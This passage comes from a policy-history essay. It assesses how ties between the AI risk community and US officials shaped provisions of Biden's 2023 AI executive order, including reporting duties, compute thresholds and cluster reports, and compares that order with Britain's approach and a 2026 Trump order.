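Britain therefore had an agreement on testing more than a year before the American institute signed its own with OpenAI and Anthropic. An interested prime minister and one well-connected adviser achieved this within months. Getting leaders to take the danger seriously and companies to cooperate evidently did not require contacts inside government dating from 2021.

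The agreement was voluntary, however, and the companies refused when officials asked for the model weights. The government dropped the request, and officials later conceded in private that they should not have made it. The government did win a promise that the companies would not log its tests. Britain did not introduce a reporting duty or a legal compute threshold in 2023.

TIME points out that Britain has little jurisdiction over the most powerful AI companies, nearly all of which are American. British officials therefore had good reason to stay friendly with those companies, whatever their own staff believed. Insiders may not be the reason the United States got compulsory rules.

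The AI risk community also had some influence in Britain. The Frontier AI Taskforce described its advisory board as a bridge between AI researchers and the national security establishment. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* names ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, and Anne Keast-Butler, who heads the intelligence agency GCHQ, as members of the board. ARC's evaluation team and the Center for AI Safety were early partners of the Taskforce.

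The choice of advisers drew familiar criticism. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) pointed to Christiano's earlier work for OpenAI and Open Philanthropy. Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* reported complaints about the summit's narrow guest list and "doom-laden" focus, but credited Sunak with trying to lead. The British case can show that earlier government posts were unnecessary for some purposes, but not what a government would have done without the community's ideas.

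### Before ChatGPT and after Mythos

The October 2022 export controls show both what the American group could achieve before the public cared about AI and the limits of publications. Buchanan says he and others had worked out the theory in print by 2019 and 2020, but that getting the government to act on it was still slow. In one meeting a colleague told him he had "worked out the theory, but what we're doing here is practice". Ball, who worked for the rival administration, had also heard that White House staff heavily influenced the controls.

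The controls are a limited guide to the 2023 order because Sullivan already shared the group's aim. Its success with them does not prove that it could have pushed through an unpopular policy.

Trump's 2026 order is the closest example of how officials act under pressure without the group. Mythos gave them an urgent reason to act, and they responded with tests for hacking skill. They did not require reports, publish a compute threshold, ask about computing clusters or test whether models might evade human control. Those omissions suggest that alarm alone does not lead officials to adopt the less obvious parts of Biden's order.

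Other differences between the two administrations complicate this comparison. Trump's advisers were much more hostile to regulation than Biden's, and they could see what Mythos did instead of guessing about future models. They also inherited CAISI, with staff and agreements from the Biden years. A Democratic White House without the 2021 group would probably have gone further than Trump did.

### Would each provision have existed anyway?

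The White House would almost certainly have issued an order without the earlier relationships, because Zients and Reed wanted one, agencies were already preparing rules for their own use of AI, and civil rights groups were pressing for action. The relationships mattered for particular provisions. The estimates below are rough judgements about what the White House would have issued in 2023 without those relationships.

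| Provision | Chance without the earlier ties | Most likely form | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty for AI developers | About 45 per cent | One-off survey, or further voluntary promises | Low |
| Compute threshold | About 75 per cent, if there was a reporting duty | 10^26 operations | Moderate |
| Definition covering weapons and cyberattacks | About 85 per cent, if there was a reporting duty | Similar | Moderate |
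| Definition covering evasion of human control | About 35 per cent, if there was a reporting duty | Left out, or limited to self-replication | Low |
| Reports on computing clusters | About 20 per cent | None | Moderate |
| Gene-synthesis condition on research funding | About 75 per cent | Similar, perhaps later | Moderate |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | About 90 per cent | Similar | High |
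| Reports on foreign training runs | About 40 per cent | Left for a later export-control rule | Low |

The reporting duty is the hardest to judge. White House staff wanted to turn the companies' promises into binding rules, and their lawyers knew the Defense Production Act from the pandemic. But someone still had to think of using the Act's survey power to require reports from AI companies indefinitely. Matheny had publicly recommended the Act, and the chip-control team had worked closely with the bureau that would collect the reports. Britain relied on voluntary access that same year, as Trump did later, so alarm about AI did not automatically lead to compulsion. Without the group, officials might have stopped at guidance from NIST and agreements like those the AI Safety Institute later signed.

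Once officials had decided to require reports, they needed a measurable criterion for which companies should file them. Compute was the best-known option, and European negotiators chose it within weeks. The main uncertainty is whether officials less familiar with AI would have preferred company size or the number of users. If they had chosen compute and still wanted to exempt existing models, they would probably have set the threshold at 10^26.

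Biden's drafters didn't need special contacts to write most of the definition either, since any security official would have thought of weapons and cyberattacks. Evasion of human control was a less obvious choice, and Trump's officials left it out in 2026 even though AI had become far more capable. The drafters might have copied it from the July paper without knowing the researchers, but someone first had to think it belonged in a legal definition.

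The cluster-reporting requirement is the strongest evidence that the earlier relationships mattered. The companies had not offered to report their clusters, and neither the European law nor the California and New York laws require it. Matheny proposed the idea in April, and the 2021 group had spent two years thinking about who owned advanced chips. Other officials could have learned of the idea from Alstott's public testimony, but he gave it in September, late in the drafting.

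Gene-synthesis screening had its own supporters long before the order, and Trump's officials later kept the funding condition. The earlier relationships may have helped biosecurity officials attach the policy to an AI order sooner, but those officials did not need RAND to persuade them that screening was worthwhile.

The cloud rule combines two policies with different origins. Trump had ordered identity checks in 2021, so they did not need the AI risk community's help. The reports on training runs extended the chip controls to rented computers, which suggests that the team behind those controls mattered. If so, earlier relationships produced the provision, but the motive was as much competition with China as fear of catastrophe.

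### Reed's older ties

Relationships outside the AI risk community mattered as well. Reed was advising Common Sense Media in 2018 when it launched a campaign against addictive technology with the Center for Humane Technology. Tristan Harris, a former Google designer, had helped found the center, which is a nonprofit. Harris and Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, attended Biden's meeting with researchers and advocates in San Francisco in June 2023. By then Harris was warning about AI as well as social media.

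These ties fit the belief among Biden's advisers that the government had waited too long to regulate social media. They help explain why Reed, a deputy chief of staff, spent so much time on AI, but not why the order's reporting rules covered computing clusters. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that Sullivan, Reed and Biden gave his team "top cover at every turn". Without a sponsor like Reed, the specialists might have produced another narrow security rule. Reed's network probably mattered at least as much to the order's size as the CSET network did to its reporting rules.

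### Judgements after the fact

Buchanan credited technical knowledge more than passion or money, though he acknowledged that companies also influence policy through lobbying. He said such knowledge gives a policymaker or think-tank author "huge value above replacement", meaning the next person available would do much worse. His view flatters specialists like himself, but it fits the clauses on clusters and foreign training runs, for which officials needed to know how developers train large models.

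He was more modest about the order's content. In December 2024 he told CSIS that many of the order's main ideas were "not particularly partisan", and he predicted more continuity than change under Trump. He had a motive to say this because he hoped to save the policies. If he was right, other officials could have supported similar provisions, although they might not have thought of them in time.

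The group's main funder had set out to create this sort of influence. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists among the funder's aims finding and empowering capable people, and giving governments better-informed advice through grants such as those to CSET. Open Philanthropy later became Coefficient Giving, whose *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) refers to the "compounding value of early bets". CSET seems a good example, since Open Philanthropy paid to start it in 2019 and its staff were in the White House two years later. But the remark was about a decade of grants in general, and a donor naturally hopes that its early grants succeeded.

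Critics often agree with the funder that the network was powerful but condemn the result. The Daily Beast, for example, described the order as part of a wider pattern of influence by effective altruists. Both sides have reason to make the network's influence sound large, and neither has shown which clauses would have been missing without the network.

### The costs of working through insiders

Working through former colleagues saved time but left a poor public record. Britain published the names of its taskforce's advisers while the work was under way, but Americans learned about RAND's drafts from the press after Biden had signed the order. The late disclosure made ordinary advice look secret, and critics could plausibly suggest there was more to find.

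The backlash lasted. In letters in 2024, Cruz treated the advisers' links as evidence of capture, and Fortune reported that Sacks was still attacking Open Philanthropy in November 2025. Officials may also be warier of advice from researchers who had no part in the order.

Trump would probably have revoked the order even without the backlash over RAND. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal it because it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", a complaint that better fits its civil rights sections than its reporting rules. Ball also recalls that the order was unpopular in Silicon Valley.

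Relying on an executive order hurt the policy more than the choice of advisers did. Congress could not agree on a law, so an executive order was the only way to get reporting rules in 2023. But officials could have done more to make the policy last. The Commerce Department did not propose its permanent reporting rule until September 2024, four months before Biden left office. If the department had finished the rule, Trump's officials would normally have needed a formal process to withdraw it. The interviewer at Statecraft told Ball that former Biden officials wished they had been more aware of how little time they had.

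Relying on a few knowledgeable people also meant that much of the expertise left when they did. Buchanan recalls that Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security in October 2024, "and then we were all out by January". Partly to remedy this, he had worked to recruit AI specialists across the agencies, and he estimates that they probably hired more than a thousand. But he now worries that the government has lost many of its best people.

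A statute would have been harder to revoke, but Europe's experience shows it can be slow to change. The European Commission can update its threshold without a new law, to keep it limited to the most advanced models. In April 2026, four months before the rules became enforceable, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for a higher figure, but the Commission had not committed to one.
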